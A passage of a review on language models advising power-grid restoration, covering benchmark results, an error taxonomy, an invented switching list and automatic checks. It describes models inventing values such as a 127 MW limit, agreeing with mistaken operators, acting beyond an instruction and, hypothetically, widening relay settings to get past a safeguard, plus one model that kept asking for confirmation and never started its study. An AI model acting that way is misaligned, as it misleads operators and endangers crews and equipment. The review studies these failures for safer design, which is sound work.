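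About nine of the thirteen points above the optimiser on the larger network came from letting a simulator choose among several proposals. When the model proposed one plan instead of three, the score fell to 103.8%. Making the model's output more random brought the score down to 99.9%. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Llama, the score was 96.8%, although Gemini had been the best of the three models tested on the small network. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 103.3%. With only ten scenarios, some of these differences may be due to chance.

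A useful control would be a program that picked plans at random from the same tables and used the same simulator to choose the best, but Warrier and colleagues don't report one. Their nearest-fault rule uses the same switching software as LARA and reaches only 15%, so assigning the crews well clearly matters. But that rule uses neither the benefit estimates nor the short simulations, so the language model could account for most of the difference between 15% and 104%, or only a small part of it.

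LARA also had no constraint violations, but this shows only that the simulator works, because the simulator enforces the constraints. They include power source limits and a ban on loops, but not limits on voltage or line loading, which Warrier and colleagues leave to future work.

LARA's handling of new information may be the part of it that an optimiser could not easily replace. During a restoration, an operator can report that a road is blocked or that a repair will take longer. The software then updates the affected tables, and the model plans again. This could be worth more than a few per cent of weighted load, but the published results don't measure how often such a report is entered in the tables correctly.

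### One cycle with GPT-5.4

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, by Chowdhury and Li, adds a power-flow calculation to this kind of arrangement. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in five roles, which they call agents. The agents are separate calls to the same model with different instructions. The system can connect a load, repair a line, close a tie switch to another part of the network or start a local generator.

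1. Software computes the feasible-action list. A load is on the list if a live source can reach it, for example, and a tie switch is on it if the switch is open.
2. Software ranks these actions and passes a shortlist to the model.
3. One agent sets preferences, such as which kinds of action to favour and how many steps to look ahead. Another writes four to six plans of three to six actions each, using only the shortlist.
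4. Software tries each plan on a copy of the simulated grid and runs a power-flow calculation after every action. It marks a plan as infeasible if the calculation finds no solution, if any voltage leaves the range from 95% to 105% of its nominal value, or if any line exceeds its rating.
5. A third agent chooses among the plans, with the results of these calculations in front of it.
6. Software carries out the first action of the chosen plan and nothing more. It runs the power-flow calculation again, and puts the grid back as it was if the result breaks a limit.
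7. The remaining two agents record the outcome and write an explanation, and the cycle starts again from the new state of the grid.

In one example on a 33-bus network, the system chose a plan to connect the loads at buses 5, 6 and 8, in that order. It connected the load at bus 5 and then planned again. According to its explanation, the chosen plan restored a critical load immediately and needed no preparatory steps, while the alternatives restored less weighted load or no critical load.

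Discarding the rest of the plan after each action suits a restoration because one failed step can invalidate later ones. When the breaker at Cartelle failed to close on 28 April 2025, any later step that relied on that line was no longer valid. A system that replans after each action could take this into account if somebody told it about the breaker.

Software rejects any action that isn't on the list of allowed actions, so the model cannot operate a switch that doesn't exist. If an agent returns an unusable answer, the software makes the choice itself. On the 118-bus network, a badly formed answer never triggered this fallback. Chowdhury and Li checked four of the agents over runs of 10 and 15 steps, which probably means about 2,500 answers. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can answer in the required format, but it doesn't show whether the actions it chose were good.

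### How the five agents compare with tree search

For each of three networks, Chowdhury and Li generated 250 outages and held back 25 for the final comparison. The competing methods included a tree search and two reinforcement-learning programs. The tree search uses no language model. It simulates many sequences of actions and picks the most promising next action. It restored more weighted load than either reinforcement-learning program in every setting. Chowdhury and Li also tested a single GPT-5.4 agent that received the same shortlist and power-flow results but did all the reasoning in one call. The figures below give the weighted restored load, which is the sum of each restored load multiplied by its priority.

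| Network and number of steps | Five agents | Tree search | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses, 10 steps | 2.82 | 2.73 | 2.55 |
| 33 buses, 15 steps | 4.10 | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| 69 buses, 10 steps | 3.20 | 3.01 | 2.38 |
| 69 buses, 15 steps | 4.28 | 4.01 | 3.51 |
| 118 buses, 10 steps | 3.23 | 2.47 | 2.26 |
| 118 buses, 15 steps | 4.63 | 4.47 | 3.32 |

The five agents lead in every row. Their lead is 31% on the largest network with ten steps and between 3% and 7% everywhere else. On the largest network with fifteen steps, it is only 4%, so either the agents are much better at choosing what to do first or the tree search performed unusually badly in one setting. Chowdhury and Li give no measure of spread and no significance test. They tested all methods on the same 25 outages, so a count of which method did best on each outage would have helped a lot.

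On the 33-bus network, the five agents restored slightly less critical load in 15 steps (0.51) than in 10 (0.53). A connected load normally stays connected, so five extra steps shouldn't reduce the total. Presumably the model chose differently in the two sets of runs, and the difference is a hint of how much results vary between runs. It is about as large as the agents' lead over the tree search (0.50) in the ten-step runs.

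The single agent scores below the tree search, a conventional method, in all six settings, even though it uses a strong language model (GPT-5.4) and has the shortlist and power-flow results as safeguards. The five-agent version beats the tree search and scores 26% higher on average than the single agent. Chowdhury and Li credit the division into roles, but the five agents also processed nearly four times as much text, about 95,000 tokens (word fragments) per outage against 25,000. A single agent allowed several attempts might close some of the gap, as three proposals did for LARA, and so might a tree search with a larger budget.

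The software's shortlist deserves part of the credit as well. It ranks each feasible action by

$$S = 0.40\,O + 0.25\,U + 0.35\,C$$

where $O$ is the load that the action restores at once, multiplied by its priority, $U$ is the extra load that live sources could then reach, and $C$ is 1 for a critical load and 0 otherwise. On the 33-bus network, ten steps restored 2.82 in total, so a typical load probably adds something like 0.1 or 0.2 to its score through $O$. A critical load gets 0.35 on top. Critical loads therefore tend to head the shortlist before GPT-5.4 has read a word, and some of what looks like good judgment about priorities is this formula.

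The multi-agent system was slow, taking 26 minutes for ten steps on the 118-bus network. An operator would wait about 2.6 minutes for each suggestion before beginning to judge it. The single agent took 24 minutes, so the repeated simulations probably account for most of the time, rather than the extra agents. Faster computers or simpler checks could shorten the delay considerably.

### When tools compute and the model explains

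In both of these systems the language model influences which step comes next. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs*, by Arka and colleagues, leaves that choice to validated tools. The task is to decide in which order crews should repair phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltage and current with GPS timing. A bus counts as observable if it or a direct neighbour has a working unit. Software divides the grid into zones and gives each zone a priority

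$$I_r = \alpha W_r + \beta(1 - O_r), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $W_r$ is the importance of zone $r$ and $O_r$ is the share of its buses that are observable. It then allocates the available repairs among the zones, and an optimiser that looks three rounds ahead picks the units. The language model, GPT-4o mini, calls these tools in a prescribed order and explains the result.

Arka and colleagues compared this with the same tools running without a model. The test is unusually clean because the model has nothing to add to the computation, so it can at best tie. It tied on a 30-bus grid and on a 57-bus grid with 70% of the sensors down. With 90% down, the version with the model took 7.8% more rounds on average, and about 22% of its runs never finished. Most of the unfinished runs had several zones and only one or two repairs per round. Some had too small a repair budget. In others, the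 model stopped because the last round had brought no improvement or because it reached its limit on output length, neither of which would stop a plain program loop.

The researchers also tested the model without tools. When it had to answer in one step, it switched on every failed sensor at once and reported full observability, ignoring the time crews need to travel. When it worked round by round and a person allocated the repairs, it reached full observability but needed 61% more rounds. When it also allocated the repairs itself, observability improved by only 20–30% before the run hit its limit. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a 2026 model would very likely do better without tools. Still, these three failures show that nearly all of the planning performance came from the software tools.

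The model's contribution here is explanation, and there is little evidence that it explains well. Arka and colleagues wrote reference explanations for eight rounds and judged the model's explanations consistent with them in all eight. In one round, they attributed a zone's exclusion to its low priority score, which combines importance with observability. The model's reason was that the other three zones were the least observable. Both reasons led to the same allocation, so the model's explanation was judged consistent. But an operator who relied on it might expect an important zone with good coverage to come last, when the formula could well put it first.

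### What the simulations leave out

None of these studies reports a test with control-room operators. The designs have operators approve plans or send in updates, but the published results come from software and a model working on their own. We don't know whether an operator would accept the suggestions, catch the bad ones or find the explanations useful after four hours at the desk.

The simulations also assume good information. LARA's tables contain the true location of every fault, and Chowdhury and Li build the feasible-action list from the true state of every line and switch. Even the sensor-recovery study, which is about missing measurements, assumes that the control room knows the layout of the damaged grid and which sensors have failed. The control rooms in Spain had trouble with this sort of information. A study could test the effect of bad information fairly easily by giving the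 software a few wrong switch positions.

Most of these tests also leave out time. LARA is the most realistic in this respect because it models travel and repair. Chowdhury and Li count actions, so repairing a broken line counts as one step, just like closing a switch, although a repair may take a crew half a day. A ranking by load restored in ten actions could differ considerably from a ranking by load restored in two hours. None of these studies includes substation batteries that run down or boilers that cool while the model generates its response.

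The largest gap in these tests is black start of transmission networks. The two planning systems work on distribution networks, and ElecBench and GAIA cover black start only as exam questions. The simulations used to produce GAIA's training data determine the order for restoring generators and buses, but the published method does not calculate inrush current or frequency dips.

Two other works address related problems but do not fill the gap. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on restoring convergence, which means repairing a power-flow calculation that fails to find a solution, not restoring a grid. It compares a chatbot, a single agent and a team of agents on 46 cases for each of two grids. The skill is useful because a failed calculation gives an operator no voltages to check, and someone has to work out whether the plan or the input data is at fault.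 *Exploring a Physics-Informed Decision Transformer for Distribution System Restoration* (Zhao, Wei-Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as LLM-powered, but the method uses a GPT-style network trained on switching sequences instead of text.

### From average scores to dependable steps

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so repeating the older tests today should give better average results. But average performance is a poor guide to how often a model will fail. For this reason METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses two time horizons, which are the lengths of task a model completes 50% and 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The 80% horizon is shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks, and it can be much shorter even when the 50% horizon is impressive.

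Even 80% is far too low for a restoration, where many steps depend on the ones before. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, that each is right with a probability of 80%, and that errors are independent. All ten will be right about 11% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 90%. To get through 30 steps without an error in 95% of restorations, the model could make only about one mistake in 600 steps. (This is too pessimistic where a check catches the mistake or the operator can simply undo it, and too optimistic where one wrong belief about the grid spoils several steps in a row.)

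Showing with 95% confidence that a model is this dependable would take roughly 1,750 consecutive steps without an error. A test of that size is feasible, since the five-agent tests cover up to 1,875 steps in total across 25 outages on three networks at both lengths. But Chowdhury and Li scored those steps by the load restored. They do not report how many plans the power-flow calculation rejected, or how many of the executed steps an experienced operator would have refused.

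## How guidance goes wrong

Leaving out a step and quoting an old voltage limit may lower a model's score for restored load by the same amount, but an operator needs different checks to catch them. The table lists ten kinds of error. Researchers have seen about half of them in tests on grid problems, mostly in planning studies or on simulated distribution networks. The evidence for the rest comes from other fields, or only from reasoning about how these tools work.

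| Error | Example in a restoration | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value or equipment name | A load limit that no program calculated | Grid-planning test |
| Omitted or misordered step | A line goes live before anyone lowers the voltage | Mostly household and arithmetic procedures |
| Superseded procedure | Last year's voltage limit | Software manuals |
| Assumed grid state | A breaker treated as open because the plan has it open | Grid tests |
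| Answer that depends on wording | Two operators get different limits for one line | Grid tests |
| Agreement with a mistaken operator | A live busbar treated as dead | Inference from how developers train chat models |
| Unwarranted confidence | A guess presented as a study result | Grid tests |
| Late answer | Advice for an island that has since changed | Grid tests |
| Loss of the tool | No answers after a data link fails | Inference from past blackouts |
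| Action beyond the instruction | A breaker closed when the operator asked only for preparation | Mostly inference |

### The 127 MW answer

The clearest case of an invented value comes from grid planning. Before a large customer connects, engineers study whether the lines can carry the extra load and voltages will stay within limits. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a system that takes such requests in plain English and has a language model call simulation tools to answer them. One tool finds the largest load that a bus can accept. It runs a full study at the middle of the possible range, discards the half that cannot contain the limit, and repeats. For a range of 0 to 500 MW, eight or nine studies locate the limit to within about 1 MW.

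The model DeepSeek-R1 answered, without calling the tool, that bus 14 of a standard 118-bus test grid could take about 127 MW of load. This was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW.

The answer of 127 MW looked plausible. A language model predicts numbers just as it predicts words, and 127 MW is an ordinary load for a transmission grid. During a restoration, PJM's rule allows a mixed fleet of 800 MW to pick up about 130 MW at once, so an operator who checked the figure only against that rule would accept it. But the rule is meant to protect the frequency and does not cover how much the lines around a particular bus can carry.

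We don't know how often this happens. Shamseldein changed the software so that it recognises questions about capacity and runs the calculation itself, and added a warning for answers that contain numbers when no tool has run. In a later test with both changes switched off, DeepSeek-R1 called the tool for all eight capacity questions. But it still had a written instruction not to state values that no tool had produced, and eight questions are very few. A model that invented 30% of its answers would invent none in a set of eight about 6% of the time.

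A related error occurred in Grid-Mind's development runs. When a user asked about an earlier study, the model sometimes made up the details of a limit violation instead of looking up the stored result. This is harder to notice because the study did take place. An operator who asks which line was overloaded might get the name of a real line, but the wrong one. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues also report plausible but incorrect numbers. They now leave all calculations to scripts and consider this effective, though they don't give error counts from before or after the change.

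There is less evidence on invented equipment names. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* tells GPT-5.4 not to invent buses, lines, switches or generators, so its designers evidently expected the problem. Mansutti and colleagues count "invalid actions" in their tests of agents that repair failed power-flow calculations. But that count combines actions on nonexistent devices with actions on real ones that are out of service or already at their limit, so we can't tell how many of the names were invented.

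### Steps left out or out of order

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most informative recent test of step order, uses 6,885 procedures for household tasks from the how-to site wikiHow. When one step was replaced with a step from a similar procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified the replacement 66.5% of the time. When a step was removed, it chose the right one from four candidates 73.6% of the time. When the steps were shuffled, it recovered the original order in 63.0% of procedures. It did so for 86.8% of procedures with two steps, where random guessing would get half right, and 33.1% of those with nine or more.

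These figures probably understate the model's ability. The ordering test accepts only the original order, even when two steps could be swapped harmlessly. Some of the reference procedures are also wrong, since human checkers accepted only 81.5% of a sample. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote whole procedures, an automatic judge found no critical failure in 92.1% of them.

A restoration plan also arrives in the right order, so a model that only reads it out doesn't have to order the steps. Ordering becomes a problem when a line or station is unavailable and somebody has to rearrange the plan, which is when an operator would want help. I therefore expect performance to decline with length in restoration too, but not with the same percentages, because *StepBench* tests everyday knowledge and the model has no power-flow program to check its order against.

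A long procedure also requires the model to keep track of earlier results. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models lists of simple sums in which later sums used earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. Some models gave an answer before finishing the list or wrote out fewer steps than it contained. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest ones.

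The PJM exercise on 500 kV lines is a small example of this problem. A model with a calculator would avoid most of the arithmetic errors in Panda's test, but it would still have to include the 15 miles of line that are already live.

Grid tests provide some evidence that models omit necessary steps. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), models look for the equipment failures that would hurt a grid most. GPT-5.5, the best language model at this, found and backed with evidence about 30% of the 20 worst cases, fewer than a simple ranking by line loading did. None of the models tried a remedy for the problems it found. A model that does the same during a restoration might correctly warn that a line will overload but leave out the step that would prevent it.

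One possible remedy is for ordinary software to keep the procedure and give the model one step at a time. *One Step at a Time* (2026) compares this arrangement, in 13 industrial domains, with giving the model the whole procedure at once. The model can't skip ahead to steps it hasn't received. But this doesn't help if a step no longer fits the state of the grid, or if a tool returns wrong information. The study had to exclude a warehouse task because a fault in the checking tool meant that following the procedure faithfully gave the wrong result in 41% of cases.

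### What nuclear control rooms add

Tests of language models on nuclear control room work have so far been a poor match for grid restoration, though such tests could be a close match because nuclear operators work through long written emergency procedures. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses exam questions, so it is closer to ElecBench than to a test of carrying out a procedure. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) covers emergency decisions, but its simplified plant runs on a software library for video games.

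*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) had GPT-4o advise on a routine start-up. The model read 31 measurements and correctly concluded that the power output was zero because the control rods were fully inserted, not because equipment had failed. It then recommended moving the rods in steps of 5%, pausing for 30 seconds after each. The result is encouraging for diagnosis, but the test covered only one scenario and did not involve an emergency.

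*AutoGraph* (2025), a system for automating procedures in digital nuclear control rooms, flags any step that contains several actions, because people are known to sometimes do one and forget the rest. "Lower the voltage and energise the line" is such a step. Splitting it in two would make an omission easier to see, whether a person or software carries out the procedure.

### Old pages that look current

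Retrieval should reduce invention by giving the model a real document to answer from, but it can still supply the wrong edition. Ordinary retrieval software cuts documents into short passages and returns those closest in meaning to the question. If two editions of a paragraph differ only in one voltage limit, they match the question about equally well, and the comparison doesn't show which one is in force. PJM's 2020 and 2025 operator courses cover much of the same material as its 2026 manual, so an index containing all three could return several versions of a rule.

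*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) measured this problem on software manuals. Ordinary retrieval led to correct answers for 55% of the questions about a particular version, while a system that recorded which version each passage belonged to answered all of them correctly, though there were only 20 such questions. Ordinary retrieval found at most one in ten of the changes that no change log mentioned, and the version-aware system found six in ten.

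Utilities can avoid much of this by removing old editions from the index. Temporary instructions, such as a lower limit that applies until a repair is complete, are harder to handle because the plan and the instruction are both current, and the model has to follow the instruction where they conflict. Slavchev and colleagues restrict their system to trusted local documents but have not yet added a check for contradictions between passages.

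### Three errors in one list

The following list is invented, and so is the grid. The hydro station Alder has made a black start and must send power over 230 kV lines, through the substation Birch, to the gas station Cedar. A smaller hydro station, Elm, has already energised the busbar at Birch, the conductor that joins the substation's lines. Together the hydro stations have a rating of 80 MW. A model drafts these steps:

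1. Confirm by telephone that Alder is holding a steady 60 Hz.
2. Confirm that every breaker at Cedar is open.
3. Close breaker A-02 at Alder to energise the line to Birch.
4. Check that the voltage at the Birch end of the line is steady.
5. Close breaker B-12 to connect the line to the Birch busbar.
6. Close breaker B-13 to pick up 8 MW of local load.
7. Bring the Birch voltage to 235 kV or lower, then close breaker B-15 to energise the line to Cedar.
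8. Close breaker C-01 at Cedar to supply the station's pumps and fans.

The list looks sensible partly because its order is sensible. Its steps switch on one component at a time, and only next to a live busbar, as *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics* (2025) requires when it computes restoration sequences.

Step 5 lacks a synchronising check. If the busbar at Birch were dead, the operator could close the breaker without one, and on a cranking path the far end usually is dead. Here Elm has made it live, so the step joins two islands. The voltage across the open breaker is

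$$\Delta V = 2V \sin\frac{\delta}{2}$$

where $V$ is the voltage on each side and $\delta$ is the phase angle between them. At 60 degrees the difference equals the full normal voltage, and at 180 degrees it is twice that. If the islands run at 60.0 and 60.1 Hz, the angle passes through a full circle every ten seconds. An operator who closes the breaker at a random moment has a one in nine chance of being within 20 degrees of a match. Otherwise, the surge could damage equipment and shut down both islands. A relay that checks the angle may block the closing, in which case the mistake costs only time.

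Step 6 names breaker B-13, which does not exist. It looks plausible because it fits the numbering of Birch's actual breakers, B-11, B-12, B-14, B-15 and B-16. An operator who looks for it on the SCADA screen will lose a minute. The greater danger is that a crew given the step by telephone may assume a slip and pick the nearest feeder. Suppose B-14 feeds 8 MW of load and B-16 feeds 30 MW. Under PJM's rule, hydro units can pick up 15% of their rating at once, which is 12 MW here, so closing B-16 could collapse the island.

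Step 7 uses a limit from the previous edition of the plan. Since then, the utility has put two of the line's 20 miles underground. By PJM's figures, and taking 10 megavars per mile for the cable, the line's reactive power has risen from 6 to about 25 megavars. The voltage rise when the line goes live is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{Q}{S}$$

where $Q$ is that reactive power and $S$ is the island's short-circuit strength, a measure of how firmly it holds its voltage. With $S$ at 250 MVA, the old line raised the voltage by about 2%, from 235 to 241 kV, just inside a limit of 5% above nominal. The new one raises it by about 10%, to 259 kV, before the generators' voltage regulators respond. The current plan therefore says 215 kV. The old number still looks plausible because it's so close to the nominal 230 kV, and the model can even show the page it came from.

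### A grid state nobody measured

All three errors in the list could have been found by checking documents or measurements. Often, though, the information is missing and the model makes up a value. When a user left out the location, size or type of a connection, Grid-Mind should have asked for it, but an early version handled only 2 of 15 such requests correctly. This was partly because ordinary software treated an unspecified connection as a load. With a fixed rule requiring Grid-Mind to ask, it handled all 15 correctly. *Grid-Orch* (2026), which connects a language model to simulations of distribution grids, warns of the same tendency to supply values that the user never gave.

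A model can also ask too many questions, and an operator would soon stop using one that does. In Grid-Mind's tests, GPT-4o received eight complete requests but kept asking for confirmation and never started a study.

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, tested five small open models on distribution faults with incomplete and partly wrong reports. The models could request measurements, customer calls and crew inspections before choosing switches. Their score is

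$$R = \frac{C - C^{*}}{C^{0} - C^{*}}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the outage under the model's decisions, $C^{*}$ the cost of the best plan found, and $C^{0}$ the cost of doing nothing. Scores are cut off at 0 and 1. With complete and correct reports, the models averaged between 0.060 and 0.102. With the worst reports they averaged between 0.089 and 0.172.

The averages don't show how widely results varied between runs. Each model matched the best plan in at least half of its runs, but in the worst 5% it scored 0.81 or more, which left customers hardly better off than if nobody had acted. Larger models would probably do better, but small models are the easiest to run on a control room's own computers, so these results are still relevant.

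*FLARE* has a "stale" setting that labels measurements as 45 minutes old instead of 10, although the measurements are current. The setting therefore reveals less about the effect of old data than its name suggests. Scores hardly changed, possibly because the models ignored the label. Ignoring it was harmless in this test because the measurements were current, but it could have caused harm in Spain's southern island, which lost power again after it was first energised.

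### Wording, agreement and confidence

The same models were very sensitive to changes in their instructions. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary cut the explanation of the task down to the required format, the score of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-3B, worsened by 0.668, while that of Llama 3.1-8B improved by 0.049. The models ran without randomness, so chance variation between runs cannot explain this. This test changed the developer's instructions rather than an operator's question, but Majumder and colleagues had already found that rewording questions changed the answers of 2024 models. ElecBench's stability scores are also meant to measure this effect. In a control room, two people could ask about the same line in different words and receive different limits. Even if the model is perfectly consistent, rewording a question may cause the software to retrieve a different passage.

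An operator's question can also contain a mistake. Suppose an operator asks, "Now that Birch is dead, how do I energise it?" when an earlier message reported voltage there. The model may answer without pointing out the mistake. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. None of the grid tests discussed so far measures how often this happens, so we can only infer the risk.

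This error is also hard to train away, because the operator is often right and the record wrong. For example, a crew may have just phoned to say that Birch has lost power. The tool should accept that report but give less weight to an unexplained assumption. A simple test would insert a false statement that the record contradicts into a question, and count how often the model points out the conflict.

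Models can also overstate the evidence for a correct answer. Grid-Mind stored its results, and the model later cited them as "historical studies", although they came from the same session. If the original calculation used a wrong breaker position, citing its result again adds no evidence, but the operator might think there were two sources.

We also can't count on a model to notice its own mistakes. Panda and colleagues found that a model whose first answer was wrong almost never gave the right one later in the same response. *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026), a simulation study of a synthetic Texas grid, lists ten errors. The agents' own checks caught two, the agents reported one more, the researchers had to find six by watching the work, and a review found the last. One of the six was a shortcut that made a lightly loaded case appear to collapse. An island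 early in restoration is also lightly loaded, and a false alarm of this kind could stop an operator from taking a safe step.

### Answers that arrive too late

Checking an answer takes time. On an 89-bus grid, Mansutti and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-5.6 Sol to repair failed power-flow calculations. As a chatbot without simulator feedback, it solved 82.6% of cases in a median of 59 seconds. A single agent with tools solved all of them, in 93 seconds. A team of agents also solved all of them but took 148 seconds. The tools were well worth an extra half-minute here, but the team was not worth another 55 seconds. (Success did not require every voltage to be within limits, so an operator would need a further check.)

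A wait of two and a half minutes may be acceptable when choosing the next station to start, but it is too long when responding to a dip in frequency, which is over in seconds. For tasks between these two, the problem is that the grid keeps changing while the model works. An operator may reconnect a feeder or lose a generator in the meantime, and the answer then describes the island as it was before the change. Showing when the measurements behind each answer were taken would make outdated answers easier to spot. The slowest answers also matter, and a median doesn't show them. Mansutti and colleagues had to stop some cases at their 40-minute limit.

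### When the tool itself goes dark

A blackout may also cut off operators' access to the tool. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* uses OpenAI's online service, and Grid-Mind relies on another online service to reach its models. Every answer depends on power in the control room, a working data link and a running data centre. According to PJM's planning figures, leased telecommunications may have only eight hours of backup power, while Spain's restoration took more than 18 hours. A tool that works in the first hours could therefore become unavailable before restoration is complete.

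Slavchev and colleagues avoid the data link by running everything on local computers. With two large graphics processors, their system finds the relevant passages in about half a second. Those computers need power from the control room's backup supply, and probably cooling as well. The researchers didn't test the system during a loss of power or of incoming measurements.

A model that keeps running after its measurements have stopped is more dangerous than a tool that stops completely, because everyone notices a complete stop. A substation whose batteries have run down, for example, would stop sending measurements. The model can still produce fluent advice from the last state it received, and an operator may see no difference. The software should therefore withhold advice on any substation whose data is older than a set limit.

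The control room could also lose its record of which breakers the crews have confirmed. If operators keep that record only in the tool and the tool fails, someone has to telephone all the crews again. A separate log, on paper if necessary, would prevent this. Some designs switch to ordinary software when a call to the model fails, so recommendations continue, but that software wouldn't have anything operators had described only to the model.

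### Action beyond the instruction

The errors described so far can affect the grid only if a person acts on them. A model that can send commands through SCADA may also do more than the operator asked. For example, "Get the line to Cedar ready" could mean checking the breakers or energising the line. The nearest example from the grid tests is Grid-Mind, which tended to start studies with assumed values. This was harmless because a study doesn't change the grid, but a system with switching rights that acted on assumed values could energise a line that a crew is working on.

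A goal can also lead a model to work around a safeguard. If a relay blocks a breaker because the phase angles don't match, a model told to join two islands might look for another way to do it. With access to the relay's settings, it could widen the permitted angle. This is an inference, not an observed case, but it is a good reason not to give the model access to protection settings.

Guidance can also go wrong because of the rules around the model. In the team of agents tested by Mansutti and colleagues, one agent can send a proposed action back for revision only once. If it rejects the revised proposal, the software tries it anyway. This limit keeps a benchmark from running forever, but in a control room, the software should respond to a second rejection by taking no action and calling the operator. Someone could also cause any of the errors above by manipulating the documents, messages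 or measurements that a model receives.

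## What automatic checks catch and miss

Ordinary software can stop many of these errors before a step reaches the operator. The checks range from quick tests of the text to calculations of how the grid would respond. Each lets through errors that only a later one can find, as the invented steps for Alder, Birch and Cedar illustrate:

| Check | Error it would stop | Error it would let through |
|---|---|---|
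| Valid format | A closing step that names no breaker | Breaker B-13, which doesn't exist |
| Equipment exists | Breaker B-13 | Breaker B-16, which is real but feeds 30 MW instead of 8 |
| Feasible-action list | Energising the line to Cedar while Birch is dead | Closing B-12 between two live islands that are out of step |
| Switching interlock | Closing B-12 out of step | Energising the line to Cedar from too high a voltage |
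| AC power-flow calculation | 259 kV on the line to Cedar | A 30 MW block that pulls the frequency down too far |
| Dynamic simulation | The 30 MW block | Any error in the data the simulation starts from |

### From format to interlocks

A format check confirms that an answer has the required fields and that each holds the right kind of value. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested how much protection this gives on its own. TwinGridShield is a program that tries each proposed command on a model of a 14-bus grid before releasing it. A random program, rather than a language model, proposed the commands. In half of the 1,000 trials, it was set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time. It produced 421 unsafe commands in those 500 trials, and the format check passed all of them. This result follows from the design, because Rafy had made every command well formed. But if a language model reliably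 produces valid formats, as GPT-5.4 did in Chowdhury and Li's tests, a format check won't stop its unsafe commands either.

A slightly stronger check compares the fields with each other. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, asked GPT-4o to add up three loads and fill in four fields. It gave an active power of 900 W, an apparent power of 913.2 VA and a reactive power of 100 var. The first two values are correct, and together they fix the third:

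$$Q = \sqrt{S^2 - P^2} = \sqrt{913.2^2 - 900^2} \approx 154.7 \text{ var}$$

One line of code would have caught the error, which a reader would probably miss.

Software checks that equipment exists by looking up each name in the utility's equipment list. This check rejects B-13, which isn't in the list, but accepts any real breaker, including the wrong one. The utility could catch some of these errors by requiring each step to name both the breaker and the load behind it. A step that paired B-16 with 8 MW would then fail because the load behind B-16 is not 8 MW.

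The feasible-action list also takes the state of the grid into account. For example, *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics* has a rule that equipment can go live only next to a live busbar. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* has a similar rule and also requires a generator to wait until its bus has been live for at least one step. Both methods assume that equipment stays on once it is connected, which is reasonable for a plan drawn up in advance. During a real restoration, the software has to rebuild the list after every trip. Otherwise, in Spain, it would have kept offering steps from the southern island after that island lost power.

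The list of available options can also account for effects that last only seconds. *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids* (2025) plans restarts from inverters on a distribution network, where the inrush current of transformers is a serious problem. Its "switch blocking" function removes high-risk switching from the list. A language model that had to choose from the remaining options couldn't recommend those steps.

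An interlock is a rule in the switchgear or its control system that prevents a switch from operating unless certain conditions hold. One common interlock prevents a crew from closing an earthing switch onto a live line. The relay that checks phase angles before a breaker joins two islands works in a similar way. It blocks B-12 even if the model, the operator and the feasible-action list all missed the second island, because it directly measures the voltage on both sides of the breaker. Some interlocks run in the control centre and use switch positions from SCADA. These are less reliable after a blackout, when some of those positions may be wrong.

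### What a power-flow calculation adds

The two main kinds of power-flow check are DC and AC. A DC power flow simplifies the equations so a computer can solve them in one step, but it leaves out voltage levels and reactive power. It can show that a line would carry too much power, but not that the line to Cedar would reach 259 kV. An AC power flow includes both voltage levels and reactive power. TwinGridShield uses the DC version, and Chowdhury and Li use the AC version. A DC check alone is not enough for a black start, where one of the main dangers is high voltage on lines carrying little power.

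The steady-state calculation takes very little time. Rafy reports a median of 0.18 milliseconds for the format check and DC power flow together, and 0.44 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases. The 95% figure for the format check alone was 0.48 milliseconds, but the difference is measurement noise, since a part can't take longer than the whole. A real transmission grid has thousands of buses and needs AC power flow, which takes longer. Still, most of the delay in these systems seems to come from the language model and from repeating the calculation for many plans. When Rojas and colleagues scheduled electric-vehicle charging, the solver needed less than a second, while a language model that called the same solver took about 30 seconds. Rojas and colleagues, Rafy, and Chowdhury and Li don't report times for an interlock or a dynamic simulation.

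A language model can't replace a solver for calculating voltages and line flows. Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the data for standard test grids and asked for both. Without a solver, its line flows were wrong by an average of 3 MW on the 14-bus grid and 99 MW on the 118-bus grid. With a solver, the average error was about 0.0025 MW on both. Having a second model review the first one's figures is therefore a poor substitute for computing them, although it might catch a missing step.

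The model can still misreport the solver's result, so Rojas and colleagues also compare every number in the answer with the solver's output. They suggest tolerances of 0.001 of nominal voltage for bus voltages and 1% for line flows. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a design for transmission control rooms, also requires every number an operator sees to come from conventional software. The model may choose the tool, fill in its inputs and explain the result, but the operator keeps final authority.

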